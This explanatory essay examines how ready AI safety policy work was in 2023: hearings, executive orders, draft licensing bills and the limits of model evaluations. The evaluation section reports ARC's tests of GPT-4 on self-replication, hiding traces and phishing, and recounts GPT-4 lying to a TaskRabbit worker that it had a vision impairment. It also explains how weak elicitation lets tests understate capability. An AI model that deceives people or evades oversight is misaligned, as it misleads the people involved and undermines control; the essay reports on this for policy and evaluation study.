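# What the AI safety field was unprepared for when governments turned to AI in 2023

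## What did governments ask for in 2023, and what would being prepared have meant?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Before 2023 the field consisted of a few hundred researchers, the organisations that employed them and a handful of donors. Their work ranged from experiments on neural networks to papers on what states might one day do about very capable machines, and few officials took much notice. Official interest grew after the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and grew faster after it released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of 2023 the United States Senate, the White House, the British government and the European Union had all turned their attention to AI and wanted help from people who understood it.

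A period like this is a policy window, a short time when officials are willing to act on a problem and are looking for solutions they can use. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, wrote that groups worried about the most advanced AI saw such a window open in late 2022 and worked hard to use it. These groups had plenty of warnings, but an official who accepts a warning still needs a way to act on it, such as a clause for a bill, a test to order, a number to write into a rule, or somebody to hire.

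### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In early 2023, the frontier models were GPT-4 and its closest rivals. Developers train such a model by running a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a huge body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

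Officials cared most about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon. The results depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools or further training to get the model to perform as well as it can. Without that effort, an evaluation can greatly underestimate what the model can do.

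An audit is broader than a test, and involves someone independent of the developer examining the model or the company against stated criteria. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model queries and read the replies. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's weights and internal computations. Interpretability is the study of how those computations produce the model's behaviour. A technical standard is an agreed, published specification of how to do or measure something. Lawmakers like standards because a statute can refer to one instead of spelling out the method.

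### The field at the end of 2022

80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice, estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide (plausibly 200 to 1,000) worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. It classed roughly three quarters of them as technical researchers and the rest as working on governance, strategy or advocacy. It put spending on the problem at around $50 million for 2020. These estimates are rough because they depend on who counts as working "directly", and they leave out most academics who studied bias, privacy or reliability, some of whom knew legislators far better. Still, they suggest that about a hundred people in total were working on governance questions across all countries.

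OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies that built the models, did much of the technical work. Small non-profits also did some, including the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research in Berkeley. The better-known governance groups were the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, the Future of Life Institute, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also worked on issues other than safety. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded a large share of the technical and governance work, mostly with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

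### What officials wanted, and how long they had

The field began with two open letters. On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful, and said governments should impose one if the companies refused. The signatories also wanted regulators, audits and liability rules, but covered them in one paragraph. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It drew a great deal of attention but contained no request for specific government action.

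In spring 2023, the Center for AI Safety compiled the proposals then in circulation for readers of its newsletter: a national AI regulator, clearer liability for harm, enforcement through software on the chips used for training, no AI in nuclear command, and more federal money for safety research. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a dozen tentative ideas in April. An official could have acted on the nuclear and funding proposals more or less as written. The others needed legal or technical work, or both, before anyone could vote on them.

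On 16 May, nine weeks after GPT-4's release, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI. According to a rush transcript (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), John Kennedy of Louisiana told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it anyway, then asked each of them for two or three rules in plain English. "Please don't just use concepts," he told Marcus. Marcus proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and funding for safety research. Altman proposed an agency to license models above a certain capability level, tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether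 Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to provide recommendations instead.

Other exchanges were similar. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii could not picture a licensing scheme and asked which existing agency it should resemble. Marcus leaned towards the drug regulator but added that he was no expert. When Chris Coons of Delaware asked which international body should bring governments together, Marcus said he did not feel qualified to choose. These answers are poor evidence of what specialists had ready, because they came from three people answering live in rounds of a few minutes. The questions are more useful for judging what senators lacked, since several of them already liked the idea of an agency and wanted to know its scope, staff and procedures.

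Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced his own AI effort in April and consulted more than 100 people before presenting a framework on 21 June, according to a law firm's briefing, Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023). In his speech launching it, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he said that Congress was "starting from scratch" and that even experts weren't sure which questions policymakers should be asking. He planned a series of AI Insight Forums in the autumn to do "years of work in a matter of months". Their ten topics included "asking the right questions", which came first, and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". Axios (2023) reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation, so the useful thing for outsiders to bring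 was material that a committee could turn into a bill. They had twelve weeks between the speech and the first forum, on 13 September.

Senator Josh Hawley complained that "nothing is advancing" shortly after he and Richard Blumenthal had put out a framework centred on licences from an independent oversight body. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* said the framework still had to be turned into concrete policy. It also described AI policy discussion as "often conceptual", in contrast to the many concrete bills on digital platforms. Coming from a safety organisation, this comes close to an admission that the field had few concrete policies to offer.

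The White House moved sooner, partly because it asked only for voluntary commitments. Seven companies made eight of them on 21 July, two months after the administration announced new efforts on responsible AI and six months after the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) gives these dates. The companies promised to red-team their new models, which means having people attack a system to find its flaws, and to look at areas including weapons, hacking and self-replication. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market.

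Officials needed a test to name in the companies' pledges, and they had none. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry" and had the companies promise to work with NIST's framework or with "future standards related to red-teaming". When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a bridge to government action and said an executive order was on the way.

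President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October. It covers jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. On severe risks, Biden called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for red-team tests and start work on benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy had the same period to plan tools that could detect nuclear, chemical and biological threats in a model's output. The Commerce Department had only 90 days to start requiring developers of the most capable models to report their training plans, security measures and test results.

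So companies would have to give the government test results about six months before NIST had to issue guidance on testing. Until that guidance arrived, developers would report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events. An interim threshold of training compute determined which models the requirement covered. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code.

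Two days after Biden signed his executive order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. They also agreed to develop evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools and public-sector expertise. On the second day, a smaller group without China met the leading companies to discuss testing models before and after deployment. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they found evaluation "a complex technical challenge", planned to explore secondments to build up staff, and expected to develop shared standards only "in due course".

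Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own, inside NIST, the same week. The British institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies would deploy in 2024. That left it months to recruit people who could test frontier models, almost all of whom worked for the developers or for a few small non-profits. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the countries at the summit also agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science, which researchers could write with skills they already had.

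The European Union had a different problem, because it already had a bill. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it around uses of AI. The Center for AI Safety counted eight "high-risk" applications, including hiring and criminal justice, and ChatGPT didn't fit any one of them in particular. In spring 2023, more than 50 experts signed a letter arguing that the Act should also cover general-purpose systems. The European Parliament added duties for their developers to its version in June, and negotiators reached a deal in December, a year after ChatGPT's release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled to modify" the Act. EU lawmakers were already legislating, so they needed, within about six months, definitions and obligations that would fit into a half-finished statute.

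### Four kinds of gap

The field could be unprepared in four ways. The thing an official needed may have been absent, meaning nobody had thought of it or begun it. It may have been only an idea, which people had named and argued for without working out what an official would sign, run or measure. It may have been untested, meaning somebody had worked it out in detail but nobody had tried it on a real model or in a real agency. Or it may have been undelivered, meaning it was finished and sound but there was nobody to take it to the official who could use it. The remedies differ, and so does the time they take. A good lawyer can turn an idea into a clause within weeks, but trying out a new test can take many months, and earning an official's trust often takes longer.

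One exchange from the May hearing shows how the measure works. Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that any law would need to define what it regulated, and he asked Altman to propose a definition. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he would prefer to define the scope by capability and require a licence for models that could do certain things. Asked which things, he wanted to follow up with the senator's office. When pressed, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

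A definition by capability was not absent, since Altman had one in mind, but he had not worked out how much manipulation would count, on what test, or compared with what. On his evidence, it was an idea only. He was one witness improvising, so a fairer check is the executive order, which government lawyers produced five and a half months later with far better access to experts. It defined the models of concern as those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk, for instance by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological or chemical weapons. That is usable legal text, but nobody had settled what "substantially" meant or which test would reveal it, and the interim reporting duty rested on compute instead. Between May and October, the definition had gone from an idea only to untested. It was never undelivered, because the White House was asking for it.

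To get further, somebody would have needed a test with a pass mark, trials on existing models, and evidence that two competent testers would reach the same answer. Some of this was impossible in 2023, however well anyone had prepared. As Leicht points out, most of the truly harmful capabilities had not yet appeared, so advocates were trying to regulate technologies that did not exist. Until a model has a given capability, testers can check a test for false alarms but cannot confirm that it detects the capability. In those cases, the best available preparation was a detailed draft of the test and people in government who could finish it when the evidence came in. Leicht goes further and argues that advocates should have used the period of government attention to build institutions such as the safety institutes, and left binding rules for later. He concedes that this argument is weaker if dangerous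 capabilities arrive suddenly.

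## Was there draft law ready to give to legislators?

A month before the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), a list of federal policies he thought would lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Many people had been asking him for such ideas. He warned that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail for a government to implement it immediately. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, but he was not writing on behalf of either.

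### What the twelve ideas lacked

Muehlhauser listed the ideas in no particular order, but they fall into four groups. Three concern the chips and data centres that developers need for training, four would regulate frontier models, two would fund research, and three would change or add to ordinary business law. Alignment research, in the table below, is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An antitrust safe harbour would let rival companies cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution.

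| Group | Idea | What the published list left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Security features on advanced chips | Which features to require, and from what date |
| | Tracking chips and licensing large clusters | How many chips make a large cluster, and who issues the licence |
| | Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds |
| Frontier models | Export controls on models | The threshold, and which customers may still use a model online |
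| | Licences to develop a frontier model | Which models, and what an applicant must show |
| | Information security | How much security is enough |
| | Testing and evaluation | Which tests, what counts as a pass, and who qualifies as an auditor |
| Research money | Alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Which kinds of research, and how much money |
| | Defensive information security | How much money, and through which agency |
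| Business law | Antitrust safe harbour | Which joint work would qualify |
| | Incident reporting | Which incidents, and who receives the reports |
| | Liability for harm | Who pays, and whether a victim must prove negligence |

The two research items came closest to something an official could use, because an official can write a budget line with little more than a sum, a purpose and an agency to spend it. But Muehlhauser warned that a loosely specified research programme could widen the gap between what AI can do and the methods available to control it. For chip tracking, a regulator could borrow the threshold from the export controls of October 2022. The rules for models were the least developed. Muehlhauser wanted "extra-stringent" testing, some of it by an independent auditor "meeting certain criteria", but did not give the criteria.

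The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He opposed several of the ideas outright, including the chip security features, which he saw as a plan to monitor all computing. He was less hostile to chip tracking, licences, security and testing, but complained that he didn't know how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended or who was to "make the call", and even a friendly senator would have had to ask both questions.

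However, Muehlhauser also said that experts had begun to draft possible details for most of the twelve ideas, and that all of them had received far more scrutiny than his short post showed. As a grantmaker at a major funder, he was in a good position to know, but he left those details out, so it is hard to judge how far the experts had got. His post ended with a form for people who wanted to help develop or promote the ideas, which suggests he thought most of the work lay ahead.

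### Ideas in quantity

The field had many proposals. The reading list *AI policy ideas* includes Muehlhauser's post, a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can verify, and a 2021 follow-up by Avin and colleagues. By July 2023, so many people had compiled lists of proposals that someone was maintaining a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*.

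Abi Olvera and the research organisation Rethink Priorities went furthest, with a database of 443 policy ideas that Olvera gathered between mid-2022 and early 2023. Many came from private Google Docs, and others from correspondence and public reports. She focused on actions the United States might take within five to ten years. The total is somewhat inflated because she kept some near-duplicates that differed in wording or source. She also cautioned that a few of the ideas might do harm.

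Olvera gave the ideas loose ratings for impact, feasibility and specificity, mostly in a hurry and without a second reviewer. She also built a view for researchers that showed only promising ideas that were not very specific or that she had rated with low confidence, so that someone could develop them. She gave access only to people already working on AI policy from the standpoint of existential risk, and asked them not to publish details of the contents. Most congressional aides would have had to hear of an idea from one of those people. The database is strong evidence that the ideas existed before the policy window opened, but it does little to show that anyone could have used them.

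### From an idea to a text

A statute has to settle who must do what, by when, who checks, and what happens to those who refuse, while an idea only names a result that somebody wants. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy (not the Center for AI Safety), illustrated the difference in 2025. His example of an idea was "The government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location." His concrete version has the Department of Energy hire three full-time agents to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every A100 and H100, two types of Nvidia chip. Three people may be too few, but an official can cost, dispute or amend that proposal.

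Outsiders don't have to draft perfectly, because Congress's Office of the Legislative Counsel puts the finishing touches on bills. Green-Lowe pointed out that a very helpful bill may be only three pages long, and he also accepted a sufficiently detailed white paper as a substitute. His model was a Federation of American Scientists proposal for an AI early-warning system, which included a budget, a staff estimate, a place in government and a step-by-step procedure. A legislator who liked it could hand it to the drafting office. Policy decisions at this level of detail are in short supply, and lawyers in Congress can't make them for a policy they don't know.

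### Licensing frontier models, clause by clause

Muehlhauser proposed licensing frontier models. A first attempt at the statute might read, "No person may develop a frontier model without a licence." Almost every word of that sentence leaves something open. The Center for AI Policy tried to fill these gaps with the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The act is model legislation, meaning a complete statutory text that outsiders write for a legislator to adopt or adapt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*. He supported most of its aims, which makes his complaints about the clauses more telling.

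A drafter must first define which models the law covers. Compute is easy to count, but lawmakers worry about capabilities. The Center for AI Policy used both to sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems that used less than 10^24 FLOP in their final training run started in the lowest tier, which carried no duties, and the rest started at "medium concern". A system became "high concern" if it had a capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it was at or very near the frontier. The highest tier was left for the regulator to define within twelve months.

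Even a law with a compute threshold has to specify which training counts towards it. California's 2025 law sets its threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a law counts only the final run, a developer can stay under the threshold and do more training afterwards.

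A draft law also has to say which event triggers a duty. To "develop" a model could mean buying the chips, starting the training run or releasing the product. The bill required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment, and a new permit for each substantial change. Medium-concern developers needed no permit, but they had to register a training plan, test the model every month, and stop training if it scored 80 per cent on any of the listed benchmarks. A developer also had to reapply before adding "features" that its training permit had not covered. Zvi couldn't work out what a feature was, or whether the term included tools that a company builds around a model without retraining it.

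Congressional offices kept asking Green-Lowe's group which cabinet department would house the regulator, so its staff studied the organisation charts of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and talked to people at NIST. NIST was the obvious candidate because the White House already relied on it for guidance on testing, but it does not regulate anyone, and its employees did not want an enforcement role. Green-Lowe doubted that a literature review would have revealed their reluctance, since academics rarely cite an agency's preferences. His group eventually concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024.

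The 2024 bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. The agency could have paid up to 150 per cent of normal federal salaries in many posts. Anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years would have been barred from its senior posts. That rule protects against regulatory capture, but in 2024 it would also have excluded many of the people who knew how to test frontier models.

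Each permit carried its own duties. A data-centre operator had to know its customers and guard against theft and hacking. A company training a model had to set a maximum compute budget, predict what the model would be able to do, and plan to halt training if the prediction was wrong. A company deploying a model had to monitor it and be ready to shut it down. The regulator could also demand outside audits and insurance.

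Under the bill, panels would score applications against lists of criteria. One criterion for deployment was the applicant's evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably behave as its developers intended under plausible conditions. No accepted test for this existed, and better drafting could not have supplied one. The bill also left the passing score to the regulator, so Zvi worried that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved.

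The bill also had to address models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot monitor or recall copies on other people's machines. It required the regulator to weigh the risks and benefits of such models fairly and make no automatic determinations. Zvi thought this avoided the problem, because a high-concern model with public weights would fail five of the eight deployment criteria regardless of what the regulator weighed. Supporters and opponents of open models had been able to agree on the phrase "license frontier models", but this clause made them choose how the law should treat open models.

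The bill made it a felony to train a high-concern model after the regulator had refused a permit, with 10 to 25 years in prison for the people responsible. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour carrying six months to a year. As Zvi noticed, somebody who never applied could face a lighter penalty than somebody who applied, was refused and went ahead anyway. A one-line amendment could fix this, but only once somebody had drafted the clause.

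An applicant also needs a way to contest a refusal. Under the bill, three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days with help from technical evaluators. A company that lost could appeal to a standing board and then to the courts. This resembles ordinary administrative law, which tries to protect people from wrongful refusals. Zvi objected that a wrongful approval is the worse error here, and that the bill gave companies several attempts to obtain one.

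Last, the statute has to keep working as the technology changes. The head of the agency would review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. Zvi wanted the review to also cover thresholds that had become unnecessary. Urgent rules could take effect at once, without the usual 60-day wait for congressional review. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue another that differed by at least 20 per cent in one material threshold or consequence, and the law would treat it as new.

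### Too rigid, and too powerful

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is the legal term for a rule that requires official permission before publishing. Zvi's quotation from Duffield doesn't include an argument for this claim. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He objected specifically to the section on rulemaking, which he saw as an attempt to get around Congress and the courts. Zvi defended most of that section because Congress could still overturn a rule, but he agreed about the 20 per cent clause and wanted it removed.

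In 2025, another critic told Green-Lowe that his group's model legislation was too prescriptive because it put technical definitions into a statute that Congress would rarely revisit. The critic said that all models might one day pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or that models might become dangerous well below it. Green-Lowe replied that the agency could change every technical threshold by regulation, and that one of its deputy heads would be responsible for keeping the rules current. The critic answered that the methods of control might also go out of date. Green-Lowe's reply answers the objection about thresholds, but the agency could not have replaced permits with a different system on its own authority.

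The power to rewrite definitions keeps the bill from becoming outdated, but it is also what Chilson disliked. Drafters can compromise between the two complaints but can't fully satisfy both, and an outline lets everyone postpone the choice.

The bill's emergency powers let the President suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development for up to a year. Green-Lowe argued that without a plan in law, officials facing an AI emergency might do too little while they worked out what they were allowed to do, or panic and nationalise all advanced AI over a marginal threat. This is a fair argument for writing some emergency powers in advance, but it doesn't establish how broad they should be. The bill also authorised "any other actions" consistent with the statute that the agency thought necessary against an imminent major risk.

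Zvi showed the bill to an acquaintance who worked on political causes unrelated to AI, without first giving his own opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1", but thought that creating a new agency was a serious mistake because an existing one could start sooner. One anonymous reader's opinion is weak evidence, but the objection was about administration and came from someone with experience of government, which the founders of the Center for AI Policy had lacked.

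### What became of the bill

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. In its launch announcement, it said it had already proposed legislation on licensing, hardware monitoring and liability, and wanted to pass something in "this policy window". It published the full text of its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) in March 2024, almost exactly a year after GPT-4 came out, and formally launched it on 9 April with *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A handful of people had written a complete licensing bill in about nine months, so the field could probably have had one by spring 2023 if somebody had begun in mid-2022.

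The bill had no sponsors in Congress when it came out, according to a report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By July 2024 the Center for AI Policy was also promoting smaller requests on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers, in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024). In April 2025 the group rewrote the model bill to suit a Republican Congress. Under the new version, private auditors would do most of the checking, and a small government office could block a model's deployment if it found the audit inadequate. The group conceded in *Model Legislation* (2025) that even this version was ambitious compared with anything Congress was discussing.

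Green-Lowe reported that by May 2025 the staff of the Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted the group's edits to their own bills, none of which passed. He would not name the offices, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. The group needed about $1.6 million a year, had roughly $150,000 left, and closed after failing to raise the rest. A former employee later blamed hasty hiring and internal disagreements as well as the funders. As the group wound down, its staff announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that they had finished estimating what the model bill would cost government and industry.

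Green-Lowe thought the spring of 2023 had arguably been a wasted opportunity, because the field had "neither a concrete policy to offer nor a political advocacy network" to support one. He was asking for donations to an organisation that supplied both, so he had reason to stress the loss. His own record shows that a draft law could be written, but the draft had no sponsor when it was released, and two years of advocacy did not get it through Congress.

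### An outline in the Senate and a draft in Brussels

Senators also had trouble turning an outline into a bill. The licensing framework that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 fit on one page. It only partly specified who would regulate, and left evidence, appeals and most other decisions for later. Green-Lowe wrote that, as of May 2025, the two senators had not published legislation to fill in the details.

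Romney and three colleagues, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, got further. They published a two-page framework in April 2024 and had a bill by December. It covered only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, not the risk that a system might escape its developers' control. Congress did not pass it, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Even with help from congressional staff and professional drafters, a narrow bill took about eight months. Anyone starting from an outline in May 2023 was therefore unlikely to have a good statute ready for Chuck Schumer's forums that September.

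Legislators in Brussels already had a full draft of the AI Act, with regulators, fines and a procedure for updating its list of high-risk uses. The draft had a gap on general-purpose models, which an outsider could help fill by writing a few articles. The same expertise would therefore have been more useful in Brussels than in Washington, where advocates needed a whole statute and somebody to introduce it.

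### Eleven proposals still without a text

In 2025 Green-Lowe published a catalogue of eleven policies that, as far as he knew, nobody had fleshed out properly:

- a clause in company charters to share windfall profits from AI
- an antitrust waiver for safety talks between developers
- strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm without proof of negligence
- visas for AI researchers
- compulsory insurance
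- public grants for safety research
- an international crisis hotline
- monitoring of large computing clusters
- a ban or boycott of lethal autonomous weapons
- tools to hold companies to industry standards
- guaranteed access to models for outside researchers

Four of these (the antitrust waiver, liability, research money and the monitoring of computing power) closely match items on Muehlhauser's list from two years earlier. For the antitrust waiver, Green-Lowe wanted only a sample letter that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division could sign. Researchers had proposed such a waiver in 2021, but Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had written the letter. His catalogue is one well-informed person's impression rather than a survey, and he invited corrections.

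The items listed as undrafted also needed very different amounts of work. Strict liability is on the list, but the Center for AI Policy's own 2024 bill had a detailed federal version, which Zvi thought was probably too harsh. Green-Lowe was asking for state laws worded to suit each of the fifty legislatures, and a lawyer could adapt much of the existing text for them.

Some draft law on compute monitoring relied on technology that had not been fully worked out. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of the bill becoming law. Green-Lowe's group endorsed the bill, but he said it was not totally clear how the verification would work, and he knew of no concrete estimates of the cost or development time. The 2025 version of his own bill had a more modest requirement, a report from any wholesaler that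 sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. A government could have started collecting those reports without waiting for new hardware.

The insurance rules were the least ready. The 2024 bill let the regulator require insurance, but Green-Lowe admitted that his group never found a satisfactory minimum amount of cover. A drafter would also need to know which harms a policy should exclude and who pays if one enormous claim bankrupts the insurer. Green-Lowe suggested asking an actuary to price a sample policy.

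Full federal texts on frontier AI appeared in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a few days in early June when OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, the White House had just issued an executive order, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte also backed *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier systems. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on AI development, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

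The executive branch acted without waiting for legislation. The first item on Muehlhauser's list was export controls on frontier models, and in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls on Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that thinks this amounts to licensing. The think tank also says that in August officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but declined to publish the text.

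## Could anyone test a model well enough for a rule to rest on the result?

Much of the law drafted in 2023 and 2024 relied on tests. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have halted training if a model scored 80 per cent on any listed benchmark, and Biden's executive order required companies to hand over whatever test results they had. A developer whose model is blocked because of a test is likely to challenge that test in court, and a regulator who lets a model through is relying on the test to have caught anything dangerous.

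For a rule to rest on a test, the test has to measure the right thing. A virology quiz doesn't show whether a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help. Competent testers also have to get roughly the same answer each time, the regulator has to know what a pass rules out, and the law has to attach a consequence to each result. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) treat the first two requirements, which they call validity and reliability, as basic to any science, and argue that AI testing still fell short of them two years after GPT-4.

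### The outside test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the new model, describes the closest thing anyone had to such a test in early 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe early versions for problems such as advice on weapons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became a separate organisation called METR, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown without human help.

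A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and returned the results. The model could also reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. The tasks included conducting a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one trial, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked if it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

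ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that version, but OpenAI launched it without waiting for either.

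METR later asked people not to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to publish its findings, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release.

ARC's testing team published a full account of the method in August 2023, more than four months after the launch. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent one attempt at each of 12 tasks. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password in a file system or looking up an election result on Wikipedia. One agent took more than a hundred actions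 on the phishing attack. It researched a different person with the same name as the target, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page, and got stuck in a loop on a web host's sign-up form.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the wild. A model able to replicate should manage most of them, so failing them is evidence that it can't, but passing all 12 would not have shown that it could. A regulator could therefore have used the test only to rule out that a model could replicate. That is harder than showing that it can, because the conclusion depends on how well the testers did their work.

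### Did the testers get the best out of the model?

Kinniment and colleagues said they had built their agents with "moderate effort" from publicly known techniques. They warned that their results did not put an upper limit on the model's risk, because someone with better prompts, better tools or the ability to fine-tune it might get much more from it.

Their own data included an example. With almost the same surrounding program, an agent built on the launched version of GPT-4 completed a few tasks that an agent built on the pre-release version had failed. OpenAI had fine-tuned the launched version to be more helpful and less harmful, not to run servers. That version could also take in more text at once, so the fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Either way, ARC had originally judged a weaker system than the one OpenAI released to the public.

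The same problem affected ordinary benchmarks. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, describes how companies competed on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Google's Gemini Ultra set a record with a new way of prompting and sampling answers, but GPT-4 still scored higher when both models were tested with an older method. Days later, Microsoft narrowly passed Gemini's record with another prompting technique. Any of these companies could have published a lower score in good faith, and a regulator could not have known that a higher one was possible.

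Small changes to how a question is presented can also change a model's score. Apollo cites research in which changes to a prompt's formatting moved the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points, though that was an extreme case. Anthropic found shifts of about 5 points from changes as trivial as labelling the options (1) instead of (A). Even 5 points would be a problem under a law that stops training at 80 per cent, since a developer whose model scored 82 could try another format and perhaps get 77.

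Incentives make this worse, because a company that would lose a permit if a test found something dangerous has little reason to search hard. A rule would need either an independent tester or a minimum standard of effort, and nobody knew how to write such a standard. When Open Philanthropy invited research proposals in early 2025, its list of open questions still included how to measure the effort that testers put into prompts and tools, and how much each extra bit of effort gains.

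### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester runs a model n times on a task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a success rate above the upper bound would have succeeded at least once in more than 95 per cent of such experiments. The last column below shows the probability that a model at the upper bound succeeds at least once in 100 attempts.

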